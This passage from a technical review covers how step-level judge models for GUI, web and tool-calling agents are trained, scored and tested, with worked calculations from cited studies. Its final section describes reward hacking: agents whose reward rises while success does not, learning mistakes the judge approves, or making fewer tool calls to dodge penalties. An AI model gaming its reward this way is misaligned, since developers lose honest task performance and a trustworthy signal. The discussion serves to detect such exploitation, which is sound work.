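| Total | 1,000 | 880 | 120 |
| Share of hard steps | 20% | 13.6% | 67% |

The filter removes 12% of the data but 40% of the hard steps. The hard steps are the reason a developer paid people to score the data, since the model could have scored most of the others.

Some of the discarded steps have wrong human labels, but probably not many. If people and GPT-4o make errors independently, at the rates from Chen and colleagues' audit, they would disagree on 9.7% of steps. The filter would discard all of these, although the human score would be wrong in only about a fifth of them.

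Filtering can also leave the data unbalanced between right and wrong steps. On Wu and colleagues' test set, GPT-4o accepted 78% of the right actions and 54% of the wrong ones. If a filter with those rates were applied without hints to equal numbers of right and wrong steps, it would keep 78% of the right steps and 46% of the wrong ones, so 63% of the remaining data would be right steps. A judge trained on that mix would be biased towards approval even if every remaining label were correct.

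Wu and colleagues' hints largely prevent this, and their finished dataset is nearly balanced. But the hints also weaken the check on the labels, because they give GPT-4o the expected error. A developer therefore has to choose between keeping hard steps and filtering out bad labels.

Sampling several analyses per step can keep more hard steps in the training data. If the model reaches the human verdict on a hard step 60% of the time, at least one of four attempts will succeed for 97% of such steps. Keeping one matching analysis per step would then leave the share of hard steps almost unchanged, at 19.6%. Keeping every matching analysis would lower it to 13.6%, the same as with a single attempt, because easy steps would contribute 3.8 analyses on average and hard ones 2.4.

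This calculation assumes that the model's errors vary from one attempt to the next. If it always misreads a particular icon, retrying won't help. A retry may also reach the right verdict for a bad reason, and a filter that compares only verdicts will keep it. For steps that never produce a match, the developer can train on the human score without a rationale or have a person write one. In the example above, about 5 of 1,000 steps would have no match after four attempts, or 120 if the model makes the same errors every time.

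### Training objectives

*ScalePRM* (2025) defines three output formats for a judge of mathematical solutions: a verdict on the final answer only, a verdict on each step, and a verdict on each step preceded by a rationale. Only the last two are relevant to scoring steps, and they lead to different training objectives.

Let $x$ be the judge's full input and $j$ the correct verdict. Training a judge without rationales minimizes the cross-entropy $-\log P_\theta(j \mid x)$ over two verdict tokens, such as True and False, and no other part of the judge's output affects the loss.

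With a rationale $r$ in front of the verdict, Wu and colleagues minimize

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rationale}} = -\log P_\theta(r \mid x) - \log P_\theta(j \mid x, r)$$

The first term of the loss is a sum over all the tokens in the rationale, so it is usually much larger than the second. A rationale of 60 tokens with an average loss of 0.5 contributes 30, while a verdict on which the judge is completely undecided contributes 0.7, or about 2% of the total. Training therefore mostly teaches the judge to imitate GPT-4o's wording. The judge also tends to reach its decision within the rationale. Once it has written that the agent chose PM although the user asked for AM, the verdict follows almost automatically, but the loss gives the few words that state the mismatch no more weight than any others.

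A second stage of training can put the emphasis back on the verdict. Wu and colleagues used reinforcement learning with GRPO, which raised accuracy on their test set from 63.1% to 68.0% in the main results. She and colleagues used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of outputs, one better and one worse. They paired two analyses of the same step: $Y^w$, whose verdict matched the human label, and $Y^l$, whose verdict didn't. The loss is

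$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[d(Y^w) - d(Y^l)]\big), \qquad d(Y) = \log \pi_\theta(Y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(Y \mid x)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the judge in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from the end of fine-tuning, so $d(Y)$ is positive if this stage has made the analysis $Y$ more likely. The constant $\beta$ controls how strongly the comparison counts, and $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Training lowers the loss by making the matching analysis more likely than it is under the frozen copy and the other one less likely. This stage needs no new human labels and uses the discarded analyses. But it penalizes all of a losing analysis, including any sound observations in it.

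Preference losses can also compare two actions directly. The usual version, which takes its name from the statisticians Bradley and Terry, trains a judge that outputs a single number $s$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} = -\log \sigma\big(s(x, a^+) - s(x, a^-)\big)$$

where $a^+$ is the better action and $a^-$ the worse. If the two scores are equal, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 when the better action leads by 2 and rises to 2.13 when it trails by 2. Only the difference counts. Adding 5 to both scores changes nothing, so the training gives no meaning to any particular score. Such a judge can rank three taps, but a developer who wants it to block bad ones must first find a threshold on separately labelled steps.

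The loss also treats a slight preference and an overwhelming one alike. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RM-Distiller*, had a strong model score both candidates and trained a small judge to reproduce the size of the gap:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = \Big(\big[s(x, a^+) - s(x, a^-)\big] - \big[t(x, a^+) - t(x, a^-)\big]\Big)^2$$

where $t$ is the strong model's score. With GPT-4o as the strong model, this raised accuracy on RewardBench, a test of choosing the better of two responses, from 70.3% to 72.7%. For agents, a margin could separate a wasted tap from an accidental deletion, provided the model that supplies the scores knows the difference.

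Kim and colleagues compared the two approaches on the same web data. They trained one 3-billion-parameter judge to write feedback followed by a verdict on each checklist item, and another with the Bradley-Terry loss. The second judge did worse, especially on websites unlike those in its training data, and made little use of the checklist. This may be partly because the first judge has to give a verdict on every item, while the second only has to output one number and can do so without using the checklist.

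The ratio of rejected to expert actions in the training data also matters. When Kim and colleagues trained the judge on four rejected actions for every expert action, it helped an agent complete 53 of 165 web tasks, compared with 41 when the numbers were equal. This effect is larger than most reported for rationales, though the 4:1 set may also have contained more examples.

### Turning words into a score

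A generative judge ends with a word, and ranking actions requires a number. Kim and colleagues' formula, which adds the probability of "Yes" to half that of "In Progress" and averages over the checklist, uses more of the judge's output than the word itself. Suppose the agent taps "new alarm" and the judge gives these probabilities:

| Subgoal | Yes | In Progress | No | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
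| Open the alarm list | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.96 |
| Enter 11:00 AM | 0.04 | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Save the alarm | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.91 | 0.05 |

The score is (0.96 + 0.35 + 0.05)/3, or 0.45. Suppose another candidate taps an existing 9:00 alarm to change it, and the judge gives a lower probability that this counts as progress towards entering the time: 0.02 for "Yes", 0.52 for "In Progress" and 0.46 for "No". The second item's contribution drops to 0.28 and the score to 0.43. For each item, the most likely word is the same for both actions, so a developer who read only the words would score both 0.5.

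Ties like this one are probably common. Kim and colleagues measured how often their judges ranked the expert's action first among five:

| How they read the score | 3-billion judge | 8-billion judge |
|---|---|---|
| Words, one response | 60.7% | 67.4% |
| Probabilities, one response | 77.0% | 79.2% |
| Words, average of five responses | 75.2% | 82.9% |
| Probabilities, average of five responses | 81.2% | 86.1% |

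Reading probabilities gains the smaller judge 16 points without a single extra word of output. Averaging helps too because the probability depends on the rationale that came before it. After an argument that a tap is wrong, the judge will be nearly certain that it is wrong, even if it could as easily have argued the opposite. Several rationales show how often the argument goes each way. She and colleagues therefore average the probability of "yes" over $K$ analyses:

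$$R = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} P_\theta(\text{yes} \mid x, r^{(k)})$$

The judge's F1 score at finding errors rose from 62.8 with two analyses per step to 67.6 with four, and the main tests used ten.

Kim and colleagues group variants of each answer, so that "Yes", "Done" and "Correct" all count as "Yes", and they describe adding up the variants' logits. Adding logits multiplies the odds, so it doesn't give the probability of getting any one of the variants. To get that, a developer copying the method has to convert the logits to probabilities first and add those.

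### How much rationales improve the judge

For phone agents, the measured benefit of training the judge on rationales is tiny. Chen and colleagues trained one judge on scores alone and another on scores with GPT-4o's rationales. Each judge then picked from three candidate actions on AndroidControl's recorded screens.

| Training data | Type match | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| No judge | 77.4% | 62.3% |
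| Scores only | 80.9% | 64.9% |
| Scores and rationales | 81.1% | 65.2% |

Chen and colleagues call the second judge's gain "notably higher". If they used all 8,444 test samples, the difference in type match is about 17 actions. Both judges were used on the same screens, so that difference is outside the range of chance only if they led to different results on fewer than about 75 screens. Chen and colleagues don't report how accurate the two judges' verdicts were. They also don't report a comparison on whole AndroidWorld tasks, where rationales might help more because the judge has to keep track of earlier steps.

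Kim and colleagues found a larger effect for web agents. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter judge to fill in the checklist without writing feedback first, accuracy dropped substantially. Their judge has to compare several subgoals with a long description of a web page, which takes more reasoning before answering than judging a tap on a single phone screen.

In mathematics, a judge that writes out its check can catch an error that direct scoring misses. One problem in She and colleagues' tests asks for the smallest two-digit prime that stops being prime when its digits are reversed. A model's solution gives 23, missing 19, whose reverse is 91, or 7 × 13. Two judges that score steps directly gave the faulty step 0.99 and 0.86. She and colleagues' judge reviewed the earlier steps, found that the solution hadn't properly ruled out smaller primes, and gave the step 0.05.

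The table below compares She and colleagues' judge with a direct scorer that learned from the same human labels. The results are from ProcessBench, which has 3,400 mathematical solutions in which people marked the first error, if there was one. The first two columns average the results on the benchmark's four problem sets, and F1 is the reported average.

| Judge | First error found | Correct solutions accepted | F1 |
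|---|---|---|---|
| Direct scorer | 42% | 90% | 58.5 |
| Rationales, after fine-tuning | 54% | 83% | 65.2 |
| Rationales, after DPO | 65% | 77% | 70.4 |

The judge in each row finds more errors than the one above but also rejects more correct solutions. F1 here is the harmonic mean of the rates at which a judge finds errors and accepts correct solutions. It rewards balance between the two, so a lenient judge can raise its F1 just by becoming stricter. The plain average of the two rates rises much less than F1, from 66% to 69% and then 71%.

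A developer can make a direct scorer stricter without rationales by raising its approval threshold. On a second benchmark, PRMBench, She and colleagues report that the direct scorer gets 58.3 with a threshold of 0.5, which is 8.2 points lower than with its best threshold. Its best result would therefore be about 66.5, close to the 66.8 of their finished judge. Choosing the threshold on the test set slightly inflates the direct scorer's result, but much of the apparent advantage of rationales on this benchmark still comes from better calibration. Better calibration is useful to a developer who has no labelled steps for tuning a threshold.

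Training on rationales may also reduce the number of human labels a judge needs. *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) reports that a judge fine-tuned on as few as 8,000 step labels, with synthetic rationales, outperformed direct scorers trained on orders of magnitude more. The judge built by She and colleagues overtook the direct scorer with 64,000 training analyses, while the scorer had 265,000 examples. Where human labels are the main expense, this may be the best argument for rationales. Both results come from mathematics and science, though, and *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents* (2026) describes reasoning judges for agents as under-explored.

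A small judge may not write rationales well enough to benefit from them. Zhou and colleagues trained 3-billion-parameter judges of chatbot responses using critiques from GPT-4o, and tested them on RewardBench. In one set-up, GPT-4o also chose the better response in each training pair. In the other, the pairs already had labels, and the researchers kept only the pairs where GPT-4o agreed with the label.

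| Judge | GPT-4o's labels | Existing labels |
|---|---|---|
| No critiques | 70.3% | 73.8% |
| Reads critiques by GPT-4o (SynRM) | 75.4% | 82.2% |
| Writes its own critiques (CLoud) | 64.2% | 68.7% |

Critiques helped the small judge when GPT-4o wrote them for both training and testing. When the judge had to write its own, it did worse than with no critiques. Zhou and colleagues ran these methods for comparison with their own, so they had little reason to tune them carefully, but the pattern was the same when another model replaced GPT-4o. A developer with a very small judge should first train a version without rationales, then adopt rationales only if they improve on it.

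An agent might also use rationales to decide what to change. Kim and colleagues had an agent revise its action whenever the judge's score fell below that of the previous step. The agent received the judge's comments and checklist answers but not the score. It completed 39 of 165 web tasks alone, 44 with feedback from the 3-billion-parameter judge, and 46 with feedback from the 8-billion-parameter judge. The feedback may not account for all of the improvement, because the procedure then executed whichever of up to three versions the judge scored highest. Letting the agent try again without feedback, and choosing among those attempts in the same way, would show how much the feedback adds. Having the judges choose among five candidates instead worked better, with 53 and 57 tasks completed.

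### When the reason and the verdict disagree

Wu and colleagues noticed that reinforcement learning made their judge inconsistent. It sometimes wrote a rationale in favour of an action and then rejected the action. Plain GRPO rewards the verdict and the format of the answer, so a correct verdict gets the same reward even if the rationale is bad.

Their remedy is an extra reward for consistency. A program counts approving expressions in the rationale, such as "valid" and "align with", and disapproving ones, such as "incorrect" and "error". Whichever kind is more frequent determines whether the rationale counts as favourable. If there is a tie, a separate model, Qwen3-8B, reads the rationale and decides. The total reward is

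$$R = 0.9\,R_{\text{accuracy}} + 0.05\,R_{\text{format}} + 0.05\,R_{\text{consistency}}$$

where each part is 0 or 1. With the right format, a correct verdict earns 1.00 if the rationale agrees with it and 0.95 if not. A wrong verdict earns 0.10 or 0.05. The judge therefore never gains by giving up a correct verdict for the sake of consistency.

The consistency reward can strongly affect training despite its weight of 0.05, because GRPO compares answers within a group, here of 16. In its standard form, GRPO divides each answer's distance from the group's average reward by the group's standard deviation. If all 16 verdicts are correct but two of the rationales disagree with their verdicts, those two answers get an advantage of −2.6 and the other 14 get +0.4. Two wrong verdicts among 14 correct ones would produce the same advantages. When the judge gets every verdict in a group right, it can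 learn only consistency from that group.

| Training after fine-tuning | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.1% | 90.5% |
| GRPO with consistency reward | 65.3% | 99.6% |

With the consistency reward, the number of mismatches on the 738 test actions fell from 70 to 3, and the number of correct verdicts fell from 488 to 482. A drop of six verdicts could easily be due to chance. It is also smaller than the unexplained 20-verdict gap between this result and the 68.0% accuracy that Wu and colleagues report in their main results for what appears to be the same training. The consistency reward therefore had no clear effect on accuracy.

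The 99.6% probably overstates how coherent the rationales are, because Wu and colleagues measured consistency with the same procedure that supplied the reward. Counting words can also misclassify a good rationale. "Opening the Calculator was an error, and going back fixes it" is favourable to the step, but the only word in it from the program's list is "error", so the program would classify it as unfavourable. A judge that correctly accepted the step with this rationale would lose the consistency reward, and would learn to avoid the natural way of explaining a recovery. Having a model read every rationale would avoid this but require some extra compute.

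Rewarding only the rationale fails in a similar way. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* tried this and found that the judge's verdicts contradicted its own reasoning, because it wasn't rewarded for correct verdicts. The version that worked rewards both the rationale and the verdict.

Agreement between the rationale and the verdict still doesn't prove that the judge used its reasons. It could reach a verdict from the screenshot, write a rationale to fit it, and still earn the full consistency reward. A developer can test this by editing the rationale before the judge gives its verdict. If the judge has written that the agent chose PM although the user asked for AM, the developer can change the rationale to say that the agent chose AM as requested, without changing the screenshot. A judge that relies on its rationale should now tend to approve the tap. One that still rejects it is relying on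 the screenshot. That may make it a better judge, but users can learn little from its rationale about why it rejected the action.

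## Testing whether the judge works

A consistent rationale can still end in a wrong verdict, so a developer has to test the verdicts. The simplest test compares the judge's scores with human scores on steps outside its training data. A more demanding test lets the judge choose actions for a live agent and counts the tasks the agent completes. The most demanding test trains an agent on the judge's rewards, then measures the agent's success with a check that doesn't involve the judge. It makes sense to run them in that order, because a judge that disagrees with people isn't worth connecting to an agent. The later tests are still needed, since several judges that beat chance on recorded steps have made live agents worse.

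### Measuring agreement with people

Step accuracy is the share of steps on which the judge's score matches the human one. Fan and colleagues pool the steps of all attempts before calculating it, so an attempt with 20 steps counts ten times as much as one with two. First-error accuracy looks only at whether the judge finds the first wrong step of each attempt, or correctly finds none. The alarm task shows how the two measures differ:

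| | Human score | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps 1 to 4 | right | right | right |
| Step 5: tap PM | wrong | right | wrong |
| Step 6: confirm | wrong | wrong | right |
| Step accuracy | | 83% | 83% |
| First error in the right place | | no | yes |

Only judge B would have caught the mistake when the agent made it. The two measures usually rank models similarly (their correlation across Fan and colleagues' 20 models is 0.90), but not always. With thinking turned off, Gemini-3-Flash-Preview had higher step accuracy than GPT-5.2-Chat (78.3% against 74.8%) but lower first-error accuracy (55.0% against 61.1%). On these figures, Gemini would be the better choice for filtering training steps and GPT-5.2-Chat for stopping an agent at its first mistake. A judge that approves every step gets full credit for every error-free attempt, so developers should report first-error accuracy separately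 for attempts with and without errors.

Judges that choose among candidate actions need different measures. Kim and colleagues have the judge rank five actions for the same web page, one from an expert and four wrong ones. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the expert's action:

$$\text{MRR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{\text{rank}_i}$$

If a judge ranks the expert's action first, first, second and fourth in a four-step attempt, the MRR is (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25)/4, or 0.69. Step accuracy, the share of steps on which the expert's action ranks first, is 50%. Trajectory accuracy counts only attempts in which the expert's action ranks first at every step, so this one doesn't count. Random ranking would give an MRR of 0.46 and a step accuracy of 20%. In tests where a judge marks a balanced set of steps right or wrong, guessing gives a step accuracy of 50%,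 so figures from the two kinds of test aren't comparable.

Kim and colleagues' test set, WebRewardBench, has 776 steps from 220 tasks. Most come from existing demonstrations on real websites, but 69 come from WebArena, a test environment with its own copies of typical sites, where the researchers demonstrated the tasks themselves. The table shows the WebArena results:

| Judge | MRR | Step accuracy | Trajectory accuracy |
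|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no checklist | 0.59 | 37.7% | 15% |
| GPT-4o, reference checklist | 0.70 | 53.6% | 15% |
| Web-Shepherd 3B, reference checklist | 0.91 | 85.5% | 60% |
| Web-Shepherd 8B, reference checklist | 0.98 | 95.7% | 85% |
| Web-Shepherd 8B, its own checklist | 0.97 | 94.2% | 80% |

Every trajectory accuracy on WebArena is a multiple of 5%, so there appear to be only 20 trajectories, of which the 8-billion-parameter judge got 17 right and GPT-4o got three. The 95% confidence intervals are 64% to 95% for the trained judge and 5% to 36% for GPT-4o, so the trained judge is clearly better, but the size of its lead is uncertain. With so few trajectories, trajectory accuracy can also miss improvements on individual steps. The checklist helped GPT-4o rank the expert's action first on 11 more steps, but its trajectory accuracy didn't change.

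In practice, the judge has to write its own checklist, so the last row is more realistic. The difference is much larger on the biggest group of tasks from real websites, where using its own checklist lowered the 8-billion-parameter judge's trajectory accuracy from 61.2% to 43.8%.

A judge can also do worse on another team's test set. Wu and colleagues retested two published judges on OS-Critic Bench, where half the actions are right. GUI-Critic-R1, the judge from *Look Before You Leap*, had an accuracy of 59.5%, barely above the 58.3% of the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Its accuracy and F1 score imply that it accepted 89% of the right actions and 70% of the wrong ones. SE-WSM-7B, from a project on self-improving computer agents, had an accuracy of 48.9%, slightly below chance. It accepted only 38 of the 369 right actions and 46 of the 369 wrong ones.

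Wu and colleagues attribute both results to narrow training data, which is plausible for GUI-Critic-R1 because it was trained only on phone screens. But a judge that rejects nine out of ten correct actions may also be reacting to an unfamiliar prompt or action format, and a developer should rule that out before concluding that it can't judge. People should provide the scores in any such test, because if the model that labelled the training data provides them, the judge gets credit for repeating that model's mistakes.

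### From single steps to whole attempts

Small differences in step accuracy compound over a long task. If a judge gets a share $q$ of steps right and its errors are independent, it judges all $n$ steps of an attempt correctly with probability $q^n$. The two judges in this example come from Chen and colleagues' comparison of labellers, and their training runs limited each attempt to 15 steps.

| Judge | Step accuracy | All 15 steps correct |
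|---|---|---|
| Trained on human scores | 94.9% | 46% |
| Trained on GPT-4o's scores, basic prompt | 86.3% | 11% |

A difference of less than nine points per step becomes a fourfold difference per attempt. A judge can be useful even if it makes some mistakes, since an agent can recover from a minor error such as an unnecessary scroll. But if the judge has to approve every step before an irreversible action, even the better judge will make at least one mistake in more than half of such attempts.

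Treating the judge's errors as independent across steps is a reasonable approximation for Kim and colleagues' short web tasks. The WebArena attempts average about 3.5 steps, and a judge that is right on 95.7% of steps should get 86% of attempts of that length entirely right, close to the reported 85%. For 15 steps, the same calculation gives 52%. The true figure could be higher if errors cluster, for example because the judge misreads the same page several times in a row, or lower because late steps tend to be harder to judge. A developer whose agent works on long tasks should therefore measure trajectory accuracy on long tasks instead of extrapolating from short ones.

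### False alarms when mistakes are rare

The rarer mistakes are, the more of a judge's flags are false alarms, for the same reason that a labeller's "wrong" labels become less reliable. Suppose a judge flags 90% of wrong steps and 5% of right ones:

| Steps | Share wrong | Correct flags per 1,000 steps | False alarms per 1,000 steps | False alarms as a share of flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced test set | 50% | 450 | 25 | 5% |
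| A fairly good agent | 15% | 135 | 43 | 24% |
| Successful customer-service attempts | 8% | 72 | 46 | 39% |
| Successful function-calling attempts | 3.8% | 34 | 48 | 58% |

Fan and colleagues measured the last two shares of wrong steps in successful attempts on two of their four task sets. The judge is the same in every row, but the share of its flags that are false alarms grows from one in twenty to more than half. A person who had to review every flag in the last case would spend most of their time on steps that were fine.

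A balanced test set still gives reliable estimates of both error rates from relatively few labels. The developer then has to recalculate the share of false alarms for the agent that will use the judge. Having people score a few hundred of that agent's steps is enough to estimate roughly how many are wrong.

### Letting the judge choose the agent's actions

Kim and colleagues ran their live test on WebArena-lite, a set of 165 web tasks with corrected success checks. At every step the agent proposed five actions and executed the one the judge scored highest.

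| Judge | Agent: GPT-4o-mini | Agent: GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% (39 tasks) | 31.5% (52) |
| GPT-4o-mini, no checklist | 15.8% (26) | |
| GPT-4o-mini with checklist | 24.2% (40) | 26.7% (44) |
| Web-Shepherd 3B | 32.1% (53) | 37.0% (61) |
| Web-Shepherd 8B | 34.5% (57) | 39.4% (65) |

The 8-billion-parameter judge helped the weaker agent complete 18 more tasks, a difference of about 2.2 standard errors if the runs are independent. It helped the stronger agent complete 13 more, or 1.5 standard errors. (The paper's abstract gives 10.9 points as the judge's lead over GPT-4o-mini in the same role. That is its gain over having no judge. Its lead over GPT-4o-mini with a checklist is 10.3 points.)

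The results for GPT-4o-mini as judge show why a live test is necessary. With a reference checklist, it had ranked the expert's action first on 39% of the WebArena steps, about twice as often as chance. In the live test with this judge, the weaker agent completed one more task and the stronger agent completed eight fewer. A judge is useful only if it chooses better than the agent does by itself, which is harder when the agent is stronger.

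Large differences on recorded steps can also shrink in live use. The two Web-Shepherd judges differed by 25 points in trajectory accuracy on WebArena but by only four completed tasks with either agent.

In Wu and colleagues' live test, the judge checked each action before UI-TARS-1.5-7B executed it, and the agent had at most three attempts to propose one that passed. Their trained judge raised success on AndroidWorld and OSWorld, while using GPT-4o as the judge tended to lower it. The 1.8-point gain on OSWorld is small for a benchmark of a few hundred tasks.

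A simple calculation shows how a judge with some skill can still do harm. Let $p$ be the share of the agent's proposed actions that are right. The judge rejects a share $a$ of the right actions and passes a share $b$ of the wrong ones. After a rejection the agent tries once more. A retry fixes a wrong action with probability $f$ and spoils a right one with probability $s$. The check improves the average action only if

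$$(1-p)(1-b)\,f > p\,a\,s, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{f}{s} > \frac{p\,a}{(1-p)(1-b)}$$

The table gives the right-hand side for the error rates of GPT-4o and OS-Oracle-7B on Wu and colleagues' test set. A value of 2.7 means a retry must be 2.7 times as likely to fix a wrong action as to spoil a right one.

| Share of actions right without a judge | GPT-4o | OS-Oracle-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.1 | 0.7 |
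| 85% | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 95% | 9.1 | 5.3 |

The judge may spoil right actions fairly rarely, because a confident agent will often propose the same action again after a rejection. Wrong actions can be hard to fix, because the agent made the mistake on a screen it didn't understand. As the agent improves, the judge has more right actions to reject by mistake and fewer wrong ones to catch, so a judge that helps one agent can harm a better one.

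*A History-Aware Visually Grounded Critic for Computer Use Agents* (June 2026) found this pattern when it tested GUI-Critic-R1 with two agents:

| Benchmark | Qwen3-VL-32B alone | With GUI-Critic-R1 | Gemini-3-Flash alone | With GUI-Critic-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArenaLitev2 (web) | 13.0% | 13.6% | 30.5% | 22.1% |
| AndroidLab (phone) | 44.2% | 49.3% | 58.0% | 53.6% |
| WindowsAgentArena (desktop) | 35.7% | 34.4% | 35.8% | 32.5% |

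GUI-Critic-R1 raised the weaker agent's average from 31.0% to 32.4% but lowered that of the stronger agent, Gemini-3-Flash, from 41.4% to 36.1%. It harmed the stronger agent even on phones, the only platform it had trained on. The researchers were promoting their own judge, which raised both agents' averages, so they had little incentive to tune GUI-Critic-R1. Still, Gemini-3-Flash did worse with it on all three benchmarks. A judge that helps one agent can harm a stronger one, so upgrading the agent is a reason to repeat the live test.

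### Cheap alternatives to a judge

A live test can make a judge look useful even when most of the gain comes from sampling several actions. Chen and colleagues checked for this on AndroidControl's recorded screens by having the agent rank its three candidate actions using its own logits.

| Who ranks the three candidates | Type match | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| No ranking, one action | 77.4% | 62.3% |
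| The agent itself | 80.8% | 64.8% |
| The trained judge | 81.1% | 65.2% |

Self-ranking raised type match by 3.4 points and exact match by 2.5, compared with 3.7 and 2.9 for the judge. Chen and colleagues call the gain from self-ranking minor and the judge's gain substantially more significant, but their figures show almost no difference. The judge was trained on 52,000 human scores and gained only 0.3 points more in type match and 0.4 more in exact match than self-ranking, which needs no labels.

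Self-ranking may work well here because an agent that samples its actions sometimes draws an unlikely one, and choosing the most probable candidate makes this happen less often. It might help less on whole tasks, where an agent can be confidently wrong for many steps. On AndroidWorld, the agent completed six more tasks with the judge than without it. Chen and colleagues don't report self-ranking there, so it is unclear how many of those six the agent could have gained without the judge. Kim and colleagues' main comparison on WebArena-lite also doesn't include self-ranking.

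For whole attempts, the natural baseline is a majority vote on the final answer. Fan and colleagues compared it with five judges on research questions, in the same best-of-8 test they used for the error-propagation rule. The combined method filters attempts by predicted outcome, then chooses among them by their steps. They also tried each signal alone, taking the first attempt predicted to succeed, the attempt with the most positive steps, or the one with the highest share of positive steps. The table gives the number of correct answers out of what appear to be 53.

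| Judge | Outcome only | Number of positive steps | Share of positive steps | Outcome, then steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 20 | 22 | 25 | 23 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 19 | 24 | 26 | 27 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25 | 20 | 24 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 30 | 27 | 29 | 34 |
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 30 | 26 | 29 | 31 |

The majority vote got 26 questions right without any judge. Combining the signals beat judging outcomes alone for all five judges, by one to eight questions, so the step scores seem to contain extra information. But even with the combined method, only three judges beat the vote, one of them by a single question. At least one of the eight attempts was right for 41 questions, which leaves a lot of room for a better judge.

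For every judge, counting the positive steps worked worse than using the share of steps that were positive. Failed attempts at these questions averaged 7.8 steps and successful ones 4.0, so counting a lenient judge's approvals will tend to favor failed attempts.

Choosing among complete attempts also requires tasks that can be repeated without lasting effects. Kim and colleagues give the example of an agent that books a plane ticket eight times so that a judge can choose the best booking. For tasks like that, the judge has to compare single actions before the agent executes them.

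A judge's checks can also look more useful than they are if the judge helps the agent in other ways. The judge in *A History-Aware Visually Grounded Critic for Computer Use Agents* checks actions and also writes a running summary of what the agent has achieved. On web tasks, Gemini-3-Flash succeeded 30.0% of the time without either function, 35.1% with the checks alone, 42.9% with the summary alone and 45.5% with both. Most of the improvement therefore came from the summary, and adding the checks to it raised the success rate by only 2.6 points.

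Developers should also measure the agent without a judge in their own set-up instead of copying a published score, because published scores for the same model vary widely. For the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on AndroidWorld, Wu and colleagues report a success rate of 10.3%, Chen and colleagues report 22.0%, and *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (Zheng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) reports 32.8%. Different prompts, action formats or step limits could explain the spread. It is larger than the gain any of these papers reports from adding a judge on that benchmark.

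### Training an agent on the judge's rewards

A judge that improves an agent's choices may still be a poor source of rewards, because training changes the agent and so changes the steps the judge must score. Zheng and colleagues trained agents of two sizes on AndroidWorld with outcome rewards, step rewards and their own method, which rewards milestones. They also tested the agents on MobileMiniWob++, a benchmark not included in the training tasks.

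| Reward | AndroidWorld, 3B | AndroidWorld, 7B | MobileMiniWob++, 3B | MobileMiniWob++, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 18.1% | 32.8% | 52.1% | 57.6% |
| Outcome | 26.7% | 39.7% | 55.6% | 51.1% |
| Step | 27.5% | 36.2% | 54.3% | 58.8% |
| Milestones | 31.0% | 44.0% | 57.6% | 61.1% |

On AndroidWorld, the larger agent completed four more of the 116 tasks when trained with outcome rewards than with step rewards. Chen and colleagues found a four-task difference in favor of step rewards. Both differences could be due to chance, so they give no reason to prefer either kind of reward on this benchmark. On the unfamiliar benchmark, the larger agent's score fell 6.5 points after training with outcome rewards but rose slightly after training with step rewards. If that result holds up elsewhere, step rewards may be worth using even when they don't improve performance on the training tasks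 more than outcome rewards do.

Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering LLM Tool Invocation with Tool-call Reward Model*, provide more consistent evidence. Their judge scores each call to a search engine or a Python interpreter, and they added its scores to a reward for the correct final answer. This raised average accuracy by 1.2 to 2.2 points over the answer reward alone in all eight combinations of two model sizes, two training algorithms and two kinds of task. These comparisons share data and methods, so they aren't independent, but a small gain in all eight is more convincing than a larger gain in a single run.

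They also checked whether the agent was simply benefiting from the knowledge of DeepSeek-R1, the strong model that had labelled the tool calls. In their search test, a reward model that scored whole trajectories did worse than the answer reward alone. This suggests scoring each call separately mattered, although the scores for whole trajectories may just have been noisier.

Fine-tuning an agent on steps the judge accepts is a version of this test that takes fewer resources. Wu and colleagues collected 10,000 steps from two phone agents and trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B either on all of them or only on those their judge accepted. Success on AndroidWorld rose from 10.3% (12 tasks) to 12.1% (14 tasks) with all the steps and to 15.5% (18 tasks) with the accepted ones, a difference of four tasks between the two runs. The filtered run also went through its data twice instead of once, to make the total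 amount of training similar.

### Signs that the agent is exploiting the judge

The clearest warning sign is a reward that rises while the success rate doesn't. Suppose a judge approves 95% of right steps and 30% of wrong ones, and 70% of the agent's steps are right. The judge then approves 75.5% of all steps. If its approval rate climbs to 90% during training, the reward curve looks the same whether the share of right steps has grown to 92% or is still 70%, with the agent now making mistakes of a kind that the judge approves 78% of the time.

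Developers need a measure independent of the judge to distinguish these cases. They can run the environment's own success check every few rounds and have people score a fresh sample of steps the judge approved. The original held-out set won't reveal the problem because it contains the mistakes the agent made before training.

Changes in the agent's habits are another sign. Ma and colleagues found that with one version of GRPO, their agent learned to make fewer tool calls instead of better ones. That version compared each tool call's score with the average for all tool calls in a group of attempts. This can discourage useful calls. Suppose the judge's average score is 0.8 for first searches, 0.7 for second searches and 0.3 for third searches, which are harder to get right. With equal numbers of each, the overall average is 0.6. A third search that scores 0.5 is better than most third searches,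 but training makes it less likely because it is below the overall average. The agent can avoid this penalty by answering after two searches.

To address this, they compared first searches only with first searches, second with second, and so on. The third search in the example then counts as above average. In their experiment, this raised accuracy from 41.2% to 42.5%.

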